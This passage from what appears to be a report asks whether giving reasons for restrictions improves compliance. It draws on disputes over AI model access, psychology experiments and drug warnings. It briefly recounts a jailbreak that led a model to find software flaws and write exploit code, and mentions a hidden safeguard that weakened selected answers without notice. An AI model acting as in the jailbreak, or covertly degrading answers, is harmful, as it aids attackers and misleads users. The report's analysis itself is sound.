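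OpenAI did not back down, though Anthropic later did. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), which OpenAI published that October, describes the routing as part of the company's normal safety measures and says that mental health experts guided recent updates to it. It again gives acute distress as its example, and adds that OpenAI now sends some of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, so that people get help sooner.

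A notice on each rerouted message might have answered the complaint about secrecy, but it would not have satisfied everyone. The user who complained of silent overrides also objected to the restriction itself, writing that "adults deserve to choose the model" that suits them. Turley acknowledged "strong reactions to 4o responses", and some people may have liked GPT-4o and been unhappy to lose it, even briefly. These people were end users of OpenAI's own product. A deployer would have another reason to want a notice, because its customers would blame it for a change in tone that it had not made and could not see.

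### A government order without details

On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter invoked national security but gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls this way, according to its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

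Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It complied because the law required it to, but it disputed the order the same evening. It had gathered from conversations with officials that they were worried about a jailbreak that had led Fable to find some software flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process "grounded in technical facts".

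The reason became public in stages. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" so that Fable could return. It also cites reports that Amazon's security team had alerted the White House. The fullest account was *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June by Anthropic, which had objected to the order. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

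Once Anthropic had the report, it could target the technique instead of switching the models off. It worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable returned the next day.

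No one can know whether a more detailed letter would have shortened the shutdown. Anthropic still considered the jailbreak minor after studying the report. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, officials withdrew the licence requirement after Anthropic promised several security measures, including giving officials earlier access to new models and telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks. The restriction may therefore have ended as much because of a bargain as because of a shared understanding of the problem.

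Anthropic's immediate obedience is a poor guide to how deployers would behave, because the order had legal force and the government could see whether the models were still running. A developer has much weaker powers over a deployer and sees much less of what it does. The case is better evidence of how knowing the reasons affects the quality of compliance. An organisation can switch something off without knowing why, but Anthropic had to know what the researchers had done before it could block only that and keep the rest of the model available.

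### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, the customer had heard the reasons for the restrictions at length. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let the Pentagon do more with it than commercial customers could, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models. Because the limits would work only if the Pentagon respected them, this is the most relevant of the four cases to restrictions that depend on a deployer's goodwill.

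In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Anthropic did not think Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and it believed that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when writing existing laws. Amodei also made the argument publicly, in an essay in January 2026 and a newspaper interview in February.

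Secretary of War Pete Hegseth seems to have understood the explanation. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but rejected the limits, because other suppliers had not raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

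The two sides disagreed about who should decide, and more evidence about Claude's weaknesses would not have settled that. Amodei had tried to avoid this argument in an email on 15 January, writing that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models and that the company was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values. A general might defer to an engineer who thinks a system is unreliable, at least until a better version comes out, but has much less reason to defer to a supplier's view of what surveillance a democracy should allow, even if the supplier is right.

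Openness did not protect Anthropic from suspicion either. Three days after calling the concerns understandable, Hegseth publicly accused the company of "duplicity" and wrote that its "true objective" was to seize a veto over military operations, in effect calling the safety reasons a pretext. The publicity may have made matters worse. In a memorandum on 2 March, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for now considering it a greater risk. A private explanation lets a customer change its mind without public embarrassment. Amodei had also explained the reasons privately, but by February the disagreement was in the newspapers.

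A smaller misunderstanding shows how a customer may interpret an unexplained question. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. It is unclear from the court record whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the ethics of the operation or something else. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael still cited the episode against the company.

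In a less contentious case from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its questions. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to make the model suitable for its work. The District Court found no sign that the agency thought the limits malicious or was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem. The agency knew that Claude was refusing, had someone to complain to and got a remedy. However, no one was asking it to accept a permanent limit on its authority, so its case is only partly comparable to the Pentagon's.

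The courts have disagreed about the supply chain label. On 27 August 2026 the California court set aside one version of it as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. In the judge's view, the Pentagon's conduct did not match its stated reason. The court noted that the Pentagon had previously given Anthropic a security clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million while the same limits were in force. Michael had also written to Amodei that "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk.

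On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law's definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing military work. Anthropic had argued that it could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it, but the majority replied that the Pentagon would need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. Fable's hidden safeguard had shown that summer that a developer could weaken selected answers without notice. However, that safeguard was part of a commercial product, and the ruling, as Bot Mutiny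 describes it, rested on other grounds.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes, which she distinguished from deceptive sabotage. The majority's reading gives little legal weight to a supplier's openness about its limits. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

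## In experiments, does giving a reason make people follow a rule?

Giving a reason sometimes makes people follow a rule, but it changes how they feel about the rule more reliably than what they do. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 offered no controlled comparison, but psychologists have run experiments that do. They have asked strangers for favours, set students dull exercises and put warnings on products, changing the reason while keeping the request much the same. A specific reason that matters to the listener seems to help, while a vague or selfish one may have no effect. But the participants were mostly individuals with little to lose by complying, unlike a company that annoys a customer with every blocked answer.

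### Asking to use a copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment, which tested whether people take in a reason or merely notice that someone has given one. An experimenter sat near a university copying machine in New York until someone was about to pay for copies, then asked to use the machine first.

The experimenter asked each of the 120 people for permission to copy either 5 or 20 pages. Some heard only the request, some also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", and the rest heard an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which added no information because people only use a copying machine to make copies. Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if the person had fewer. The table shows how many people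 agreed.

| Reason | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a habit, roughly "if someone wants a small favour and gives a reason, say yes", without considering the reason itself. For a large favour, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. The real reason seemed to help, but the effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

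In the study, people were no more willing to grant a large favour after an empty reason than after none. The large favours are more relevant here, because following a restriction that loses a company customers is a large favour. Popular accounts of the study tend to leave them out, and come close to claiming that any reason will do after the word "because". If that were true, a developer's pretext would work as well as the truth. The statistician Andrew Gelman traces several of these accounts in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), including a business book that credits "the power of the word".

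The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion in either direction. The whole effect of the empty reason is a difference of five people. Gelman calculates that it raised agreement to small favours by 33 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of how far an estimate would vary by chance) of about 14 points, which is barely statistically significant. The evidence that the size of the favour mattered is weaker still, at 33 points with a standard error of 19. The design also had flaws. One of the two experimenters knew what the study was meant to show, and people who got the "large" request tended to have little to copy and may have differed in other ways.

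Later attempts to repeat the study gave mixed results. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes used the same set-up with different reasons. People were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reasons. Two further studies by Folkes failed to reproduce the original result. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". This is surely true but, as Gelman points out, much weaker than the claim that made the study famous.

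In *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) compared effect sizes across these studies using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the original study, a reason had an effect of 0.87 on small favours and 0.13 on large ones. Heino and colleagues knew of only one published direct replication. It reproduced the main result, with effects of 0.67 for an empty reason and 0.69 for a real one, but its researchers had to exclude 34 of 163 participants. Two looser replications found effects between 0.15 and 0.43, and in one of them a reason helped slightly more with requests people considered large. When Heino and colleagues pooled all of Folkes' reasons, good and bad, the effect was practically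 zero.

A reason probably does make a stranger more likely to grant a small favour, but by less than the famous figures imply, and a selfish reason may not help at all. Folkes' result should concern developers, because a reason such as "We would rather you did not compete with us" is more like not wanting to wait than like feeling sick.

Langer and colleagues also showed that some people will comply without a reason if a request looks familiar. They posted a pointless five-question survey, without a letterhead or an explanation, to 40 doctors and 40 other residents of Manhattan. Among the doctors, 55% returned it when the cover letter looked familiar, such as a polite request with a signature, and 32% when the letter looked slightly odd. The other residents did not show this pattern. With about 20 doctors in each group, this is only weak evidence that professionals do routine paperwork without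 thinking. A developer might get a deployer to return a compliance form this way, but it could not get careful judgement about a suspicious customer.

### A week of reminders

Letting someone go first at a copier takes one decision and a few minutes, whereas most of what a developer wants from a deployer, such as watching for misuse, has to go on for months. A trial by Heino and colleagues comes somewhat closer. They asked students at Finnish vocational schools to wear an accelerometer, a small device that records movement, for seven days. Of 375 students, 280 accepted a daily reminder by text message. The researchers randomly chose whose reminders would include a reason, such as "Because the data you gather is highly valued".

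Adding reasons to the reminders made no detectable difference. Students who got only reminders wore the device for a median of about 82 hours, compared with 80 hours for those who also got reasons. The researchers could rule out an effect much larger than 0.3 in either direction, so a small benefit remains possible.

This result is useful because the device recorded what the students did, whereas many studies rely on what people say they would do. But the trial may have been a weak test of giving reasons. Some students may not have read the messages. All of them had already agreed to wear the device, and Heino and colleagues suggest that a reason may matter more to people who have not yet committed themselves. A deployer that has accepted a developer's terms is in much the same position as the students.

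The reasons also gave students little information. The researchers told them that their help was precious, but not what would go wrong if they took the device off. A day counted only if it had at least ten hours of data. A student who knew that might have kept the device on through the evening so that the day would count.

### How a reason could become a motive

Self-determination theory, an account of motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, explains why some reasons should work better than others. Its central idea is internalisation, in which a person comes to accept an outside demand as their own. *Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance* (Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues, 2017) reviews the theory and the experiments behind it.

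Suppose an engineer at the laboratory-assistant company checks customers' accounts for signs of misuse. She might do it because the developer could otherwise cut off the company's access, or because she would feel guilty about skipping it. In the theory, both motives are controlled, because she feels pushed. If she does it because she believes biological weapons are a real danger and wants to help prevent them, her motivation is autonomous, even if she finds the work boring.

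The distinction matters most when nobody is monitoring compliance. Vansteenkiste and colleagues argue that behaviour that depends on rewards or punishments tends not to last once these are removed. An engineer who checks accounts only because she fears the developer may stop when she realises that the developer cannot see whether she checks them.

In their view, people need to know why a demand matters before they can internalise it, but they also need to feel that they have some freedom, that they can do what the rule requires, and that they have some connection with the person asking. A company may stay resentful, however good the explanation is, if it cannot adjust a filter, cannot predict what the filter will block and never hears from anyone at the developer.

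The wording of the reason matters too. In one experiment, students in a physical education class heard that a new exercise was "important for their future". They felt more guilt and anxiety about not making an effort, but they did not come to value the exercise. That phrase is about as vague as "Protect people", OpenAI's heading for its weapons ban. If the finding carries over, giving a deployer a general category of reason (level 3) might make it uneasy without persuading it, and only naming a specific hazard (level 4) would do more.

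Adding reasons can also weaken a case. Researchers told some people that reading about recycling would help them benefit their community, and told others that it would also help them save money. Those given both reasons were less involved in the task and did worse at it than those told only about the community. Within a few days, Anthropic cited safety, its terms of service and national security to explain why it limited Fable's help with AI research. Each extra reason may have made the others less convincing, although readers of a public dispute are more suspicious than people in a recycling experiment.

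Vansteenkiste and colleagues also think a reason has to matter to the listener, not only to the person in charge. A teacher who says the curriculum requires a lesson gives a true reason, but not one that makes students care. A developer that answers every question about a block by citing its terms of service has the same problem. The researchers suspect that a reason must also be new to the listener, since people may be irritated by hearing what they already know, but they knew of no direct test of this.

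### Getting people to do dull work

Experiments on giving reasons often use boring tasks, because people need little persuading to do what they enjoy. In one, Reeve and colleagues (2002) gave college students a dull language-learning exercise. For some students, someone explained why the exercise was worth doing, acknowledged that they might dislike it, and avoided pressuring them. Compared with a control group, these students saw the exercise as more relevant and felt freer in doing it. The more they identified with its importance, the harder they worked.

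The explanation came with sympathy and gentle wording, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect was due to the reason itself. An earlier experiment by Deci and colleagues (1994) has the same limitation, though it varied how many of these elements people received. The more they received, the longer they continued a boring activity after they were free to stop.

Jang (2008) came closer to isolating the effect of a reason by giving one to only some students before a statistics lesson. According to Vansteenkiste and colleagues, students who heard no reason became less engaged as the lesson went on, while those who heard one lost much less engagement and learned the concepts better. This is good evidence that a reason can help by itself, at least for the length of one lesson.

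Steingut, Patall and Trimble (2017) pooled the results of 23 such experiments in a meta-analysis. As Vansteenkiste and colleagues summarise it, giving a reason had a medium-sized effect on how much people valued a task and how free they felt, but a small effect on engagement and performance. Reasons worked better when the task was boring and when the speaker acknowledged that people might not like it. Reasons that appealed to people's own values also worked better than reasons that put pressure on them.

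Two findings in the meta-analysis fit the theory poorly. Giving a reason did not raise autonomous motivation overall, even though internalisation is supposed to produce it. Giving a reason also made people feel less competent. Few of the experiments measured competence, so this finding might not hold up, but one plausible explanation is that people who learn a task is important start to worry about failing at it. A five-person company told that customers might use its product to start an epidemic could take more care, or it could decide that it isn't able to police biologists and drop the product.

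These experiments also encouraged people to do something, whereas most AI restrictions tell a company not to do something. In some studies of prohibitions, teenagers accepted their parents' rules more readily if they felt their parents had explained them sensibly and respected their point of view. A follow-up found that these teenagers identified more with the prohibitions over the course of a year and were less inclined to defy them. But nobody assigned the parents to explain or not, and parents may find it easier to explain things patiently to a teenager who already listens.

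### Messages about social distancing in 89 countries

*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) reports the largest experiment of this kind, which tested two styles of message on 25,718 people in 89 countries between April and September 2020. At the time, governments were asking people to accept very burdensome rules.

One group read a supportive article that acknowledged distancing was hard, explained why it slowed the spread of the virus, and left readers some choice about how to do it. Another group read a controlling article that used words such as "must" and shame to pressure people into keeping their distance. The remaining participants read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about their motives, feelings of defiance and plans.

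The controlling article increased controlled motivation, such as fear of other people's disapproval. People who read it averaged 4.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.34 for people who read nothing. People who read the supportive article were less defiant than those who read the controlling one, averaging 2.54 against 2.79. Neither article changed how likely people said they were to keep their distance. For the following week, all three groups averaged between 5.5 and 5.6 out of 7, and their plans for the next six months were also practically the same.

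This is a serious problem for the claim that reasons change behaviour, which assumes that a reason improves people's attitude to a rule, that a better attitude leads to better intentions, and that these lead to better behaviour. In this experiment, the messages slightly changed some attitudes but did not change intentions, and the researchers did not measure behaviour. People who already valued distancing did intend to keep it up for longer, so motives and intentions were related, but a short article was apparently not enough to change either very much. Similarly, a developer that explains its restrictions kindly might see fewer angry posts but no improvement in how deployers monitor their customers.

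The experiment is weaker evidence against giving reasons than it first appears, because everyone in it got at least part of the reason. Even the article that shamed readers described what distancing meant for public health. The supportive article gave a fuller reason, but it also offered sympathy and choice, and any of these could have reduced defiance. By April 2020, almost everybody had also heard the reason many times, and most were already keeping their distance, which left little room for improvement. A deployer that runs into an unexplained block on virology, by contrast, may never have heard the reason for it.

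The gap in defiance between the two articles was about three times as large, at 0.74 points, among the 1,981 people who took part within about a month of new restrictions in their countries, when the messages might have been fresher. Intentions still did not differ.

A supportive tone by itself may not help much either. *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition* (St. Germain, McKay and colleagues, 2024) found that people learned a physical skill no better from supportive instructions than from controlling ones. Learning a movement has little to do with obeying a rule, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from friendlier refusal messages.

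### Warnings that state the danger

Researchers have tested whether people comply more often with an instruction such as "use with good ventilation" when the label also explicitly states the danger.

*On-product Warnings as Reminders* (Smith, 2010) compared labels on a product whose manual also contained safety warnings. People complied more often when the label's warning was explicit than when it was general, whatever warnings the manual contained. The explicit label followed the format of the American National Standards Institute, whose standards also cover signal words and symbols, so some of the improvement may have come from the label being easier to notice.

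Smith also found support for the idea that a label works as a reminder, making people more likely to comply even when they already know about the hazard. It may therefore matter where a developer gives its reasons. An engineer who has read Anthropic's announcement about biological weapons might still behave differently if each refusal included a sentence about the danger instead of just the label "bio".

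Many studies of warnings ask people only to rate a label, remember it or predict what they would do. The consultancy Visual Expert objects that people give up nothing by saying in an experiment that they would comply, whereas in real life they might have to take a longer route or use a weaker insecticide. It also describes the burden of complying as one of the few well-established influences on whether a warning works. Visual Expert is sceptical of the whole field, but it would be hard to argue that this burden does not matter.

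### From individuals to companies

The biggest difference between these experiments and a deployer's position is how much people lose by following the rule. The laboratory-assistant company pays for monitoring and may lose customers over blocked answers, while hardly anyone in the experiments gave up money. When people at the copying machine were asked for a larger favour, fewer agreed, whatever reason they were given. Studies of doctors' prescribing and workplace password rules involve more realistic burdens.

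A student who is persuaded that an exercise matters can simply work harder, but an engineer who is persuaded that monitoring matters may have to persuade a manager to fund it. Self-determination theory describes the feelings of one person, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a company to internalise a rule. A written reason could nevertheless be more useful to a company than to an individual, because the engineer can copy it into a budget request. A manager would probably find "The developer says that this model could help someone make a biological weapon" more persuasive than "the terms of service require it". None of the experiments could have detected this, because their participants answered only for themselves.

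Deployers are also bound by contracts. People at the copying machine could simply refuse, but a deployer that breaks the rules can lose access to the model. Giving a reason would therefore mainly influence behavior that the developer cannot easily observe or that the contract leaves open, and the size of that influence can't be estimated from an average effect in a classroom.

Companies also have more time to think than the participants did. A lawyer reviewing a contract would not accept an empty reason like "because I have to make copies". An engineer glancing at an error code between other tasks might, so a developer could get away with an empty reason for longer in a refusal message than in its terms. It would still be taking a risk, because deployers have the motive and expertise to work out whether a reason is true. The experimenters were strangers or teachers with nothing to sell, whereas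 a developer may be competing with the company it is asking to cooperate. A selfish reason put off Folkes' participants even when it came from a stranger with a few pages to copy.

Of the studies Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe, the closest to an organisational setting took place at a Canadian telecommunications company that was reorganising. Employees who felt that the company had explained why the change was necessary, and had done so considerately, accepted it more readily 13 months later. The study covered a realistic length of time, and the employees had something at stake. But it was not an experiment, so trust in the management, for example, could have made employees both more satisfied with the explanation and more willing to accept the change. The study also measured how employees felt about a decision by their own employer, whereas a deployer does not work for the developer.

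None of these experiments gave companies the same restriction with and without a reason, and none involved AI deployers. The findings that seem most likely to carry over to deployers are that people respond better to a reason that is specific and matters to them, and that they resent pressure. The experiments are not a sound basis for estimating the size of any effect on deployers.

A developer could run the missing experiment fairly easily. When its classifier blocks a biology question, the developer could send half of its deployers the usual label and the other half two sentences about the hazard, taken from what it has already published so that attackers learn nothing new. It could then count how often each group rewords blocked questions in bulk, and how many adopt optional measures such as the anonymous user identifiers that OpenAI recommends. It would have to assign whole companies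 to one message or the other, since engineers at the same company talk to each other. The experiment would also have to run for months, because deployers might read the message carefully at first just because it is new.

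## Do doctors follow drug warnings that state the risk?

Doctors almost always follow some drug warnings and follow others only about half the time, although nearly all the warnings state the danger. They seldom give a drug to a patient who must not take it, but they often skip the tests that would make a drug safer. They are making real professional decisions, so their situation is closer to a deployer's than that of a stranger at a copying machine. But because regulators almost always give a reason, studies of drug warnings can only show how often doctors fail to comply when they have been given one, not how much more often they would if regulators kept it secret.

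### What a boxed warning contains

The FDA introduced boxed warnings in 1979 to highlight drugs' most serious dangers. The manufacturer supplies the label, but the FDA specifies the warning, which appears inside a black border under a heading in bold capitals. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, counted 626 drugs that carry one. Heart and circulatory problems are the most common danger, appearing in the warnings for 165 of them.

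A boxed warning is roughly a level 4 explanation, because it names a specific hazard and its consequences. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* quotes the federal rule that a label must explain a drug's major adverse reactions, the limits they place on its use, and what to do if they occur. The FDA can require a warning without proof that the drug causes the harm. Doctors can find a summary of the studies elsewhere on the label, which goes part of the way to level 5.

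Some boxed warnings help a doctor weigh a serious risk against a benefit. *FDA Boxed Warnings*, a guide for family doctors, gives the example of iron dextran injections, which can cause a severe allergic reaction and so make sense only for severe anaemia that oral iron has not helped. Other warnings describe how to prevent the harm, for instance by testing the liver function of people who take valproic acid, an epilepsy drug. In both cases the doctor normally remains free to prescribe the drug, unless it is under compulsory restrictions such as a REMS programme.

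This freedom makes compliance hard to measure. A doctor who is warned to weigh a risk and does so has complied, whether or not they prescribe the drug. Researchers can count prescriptions, but they usually cannot tell whether the doctor weighed the risk. They can be more confident that a doctor did not comply when a required blood test is missing.

### Which warnings doctors follow

Wagner, Chan and colleagues (2006), in *FDA drug prescribing warnings*, examined insurance claims from 929,958 members of ten US health plans between January 1999 and June 2001. More than 40% of the members had received at least one drug with a boxed warning that could apply to them. For 19 drugs or drug groups, the researchers checked whether doctors had followed the warning. The table draws on two accounts of the results, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Physician compliance with medication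 black box warnings is mixed* and Relias Media's *Doctors often ignore 'black box' warnings on drugs*.

| What the warning asked for | How often it did not happen |
|---|---|
| A laboratory test before starting the drug | 49.6% of 74,666 new prescriptions |
| Further tests during treatment | 13% of 51,560 continuing prescriptions |
| No use with certain other drugs | 9% across four drugs, but almost never for two that can disturb the heart's rhythm |
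| No use during pregnancy | At most 95 of almost 79,000 prescriptions to women of childbearing age |

Doctors did best when they only had to avoid prescribing a drug. Violations in the last row were very rare, partly because most of the women were not pregnant, but the contrast with testing is still striking. The tests doctors skipped most often were pregnancy tests, for example before prescribing acitretin, a psoriasis drug that can cause severe birth defects. Both rules were meant to protect unborn children, but doctors were much better at not giving harmful drugs to women they knew were pregnant than at finding out whether a woman was pregnant.

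Some of the missing tests may not have been the doctors' fault, because insurance claims don't show when a doctor ordered a test that the patient never had. But that is part of what makes monitoring difficult, since it takes time, money and other people's cooperation. The laboratory-assistant company has the same difficulty. It can turn away an obviously suspicious customer in a minute, but watching hundreds of ordinary customers for signs of misuse is ongoing work.

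A study in Boston found fewer violations. California Healthline's *Doctors Prescribe Treatments Despite Blackbox Warnings* reports that researchers examined the records of 324,548 outpatients who received a prescription in 2002. Of these, 33,778 received a drug with a boxed warning, and in 2,354 cases the prescription violated the warning, which is about 7% of the patients given such a drug and less than 1% of all the patients. About 90% of the violations involved a condition the patient already had.

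Fewer than 1% of the violations led to an adverse drug event, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Study finds <1% of prescriptions that violate black box warnings*. A doctor could therefore violate warnings for years without seeing a patient harmed, and could reasonably, but wrongly, start to think they are exaggerated. A deployer is even less likely to see the harm that a restriction is meant to prevent, because a biological weapons catastrophe would be extremely rare and might never be traced to one company's product. The Boston researchers wanted the FDA to write more specific warnings that a clinic's software could check automatically.

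### Which messages change prescribing

Besides boxed warnings, the FDA announces dangers through letters to doctors and published advisories. Dusetzina, Higashi, Dorsey and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*, reviewed 49 studies of what happened after such messages. The studies covered 16 drugs or drug classes, and a third of the studies were about antidepressants.

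Doctors complied least with messages that asked for more monitoring. Monitoring generally rose only modestly and briefly, while use of the drug fell. For example, glucose testing did not increase after the FDA recommended checking patients on antipsychotics for diabetes, according to UChicago Medicine's *Study: Communicating health risk is a risky task for FDA* (2012). Some doctors may have found it easier to avoid a drug than to supervise its use. A deployer could likewise remove a biology feature when the developer had only asked it to monitor who was using it.

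Warnings about a serious side effect worked best, though not always. When the FDA announced that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone might harm the heart, doctors and patients switched to other diabetes drugs. A 2010 warning about one class of asthma inhaler had little effect. Following it meant adding to a patient's treatment rather than swapping drugs, because the FDA had stressed that patients should use these inhalers only with a second medicine that controls the disease. Few patients had been taking both, and their number did not rise significantly after the warning.

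Repetition also mattered. In February 1995 the FDA first warned doctors not to prescribe cisapride, a heartburn drug, with certain other medicines. Doctors did not change their prescribing much until after the third alert, in June 1998. Stacie Dusetzina said that the most effective messages were simple and specific, came when alternatives were available, and were reinforced over time. She did not list giving a reason, perhaps because almost every message included one.

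Warnings about a particular group of patients often affected the treatment of other patients too. In *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*, Mintzes, Roughead and colleagues studied warnings that linked a diabetes drug to bladder cancer and named the patients at greatest risk. Use of the drug fell substantially in both countries, but in the next 11 months it did not fall more among those patients than among others, so doctors seem to have remembered the danger without remembering which patients faced the most risk.

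These results may make warnings look more effective than they are. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* points out that many studies only compare prescribing before and after a warning. If doctors were already prescribing a drug less, a fall that would have happened anyway looks like an effect of the warning. Studies that account for existing trends tend to find smaller or mixed effects.

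The same message can also have different effects in different places. After Health Canada advised in 2013 against giving codeine to children aged 12 and under, codeine use in that age group fell by an average of 5.2% a year in Alberta. It fell by less than 1% a year in Saskatchewan and Manitoba and did not change significantly in Quebec, according to *Health Canada advisory impacts on the prevalence of oral codeine use*. Doctors in all four provinces had the same reason to act, so the differences must have come from something else, such as local habits or how the advice reached them.

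### Two British warnings about the same danger

Two warnings from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, allow a closer comparison. Doctors often give antipsychotics to people with dementia who are agitated or aggressive. The drugs do little for these symptoms and can cause strokes and deaths. According to a 2009 estimate, they caused about 1,800 deaths and 1,620 strokes and similar events a year among people with dementia in the UK.

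The MHRA warned doctors about this in March 2004 and again in March 2009. Guthrie, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, tracked prescribing in 87 Scottish general practices from 2001 to 2011. The practices had 1,912 patients aged 65 or over with a recorded dementia diagnosis at the start and 3,478 at the end.

The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of an outcome before and after a dated event. For each warning, they estimated how fast prescribing was changing beforehand, whether it jumped immediately afterwards, and whether the trend then changed.

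| | March 2004 | March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk | Stroke, from risperidone and olanzapine; the risk outweighs the likely benefit | Stroke, and a small increase in deaths, from all antipsychotics |
| Advice | Do not use these two drugs for behavioural symptoms; review patients already taking drugs of this type | Weigh the risks and benefits of risperidone for each patient |
| Delivery | Letter marked urgent to all healthcare professionals | Bulletin with a limited circulation |
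| Immediate change in share of patients on an antipsychotic | Down 5.9 percentage points | None detectable |
| Trend | From rising by 0.61 points a quarter to rising by 0.07 | From rising by 0.07 points a quarter to falling by 0.44 |

The immediate fall in 2004 undid about two and a half years of growth. The share of patients on risperidone dropped from 12.5% to 5.6% in a single quarter, and doctors only partly replaced it with other antipsychotics. The 2009 bulletin had no immediate effect. Over the next two years, the share of patients on any antipsychotic fell from 18.4% to 13.5%, but Guthrie and colleagues are not sure that the bulletin caused this, because European and English authorities published several other documents about the same danger around that time. The researchers judge the bulletin's own effect to have been "small at best".

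Both warnings stated the risk, so stating it cannot explain why one worked so much better than the other. The most obvious remaining differences are what the warnings advised and how they were delivered. In 2004 the MHRA asked doctors to review patients already taking the drugs, and afterwards more patients stopped taking them. In 2009 it asked them only to prescribe carefully. Fewer patients then started on antipsychotics, but there was no detectable change in how many stopped. Each time, doctors changed roughly what the MHRA had asked them to change, which suggests that the wording of the advice mattered as well as the number of doctors who received it.

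The reasons were not identical, however. In 2004 the MHRA wrote that the risk was large enough to outweigh the likely benefit. In 2009 it described the danger without drawing that conclusion, and much of the information was five years old. Doctors may also have responded less in 2009 because they had already taken the easier patients off the drugs. The comparison shows that stating a hazard is not enough, but it cannot separate the effects of a clear instruction, a direct letter and a more forceful reason.

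England received the same bulletin, but its Department of Health also committed to cutting this prescribing by two-thirds within two years. The share of dementia patients on antipsychotics fell from 17.0% in 2006 to 6.8% in 2011 in England, and from 16.9% to 13.5% in Scotland. The target may well explain England's larger fall. But the number of people with a recorded dementia diagnosis also more than doubled in England. If many of the new patients had mild dementia, the percentage would have fallen even without any change in prescribing.

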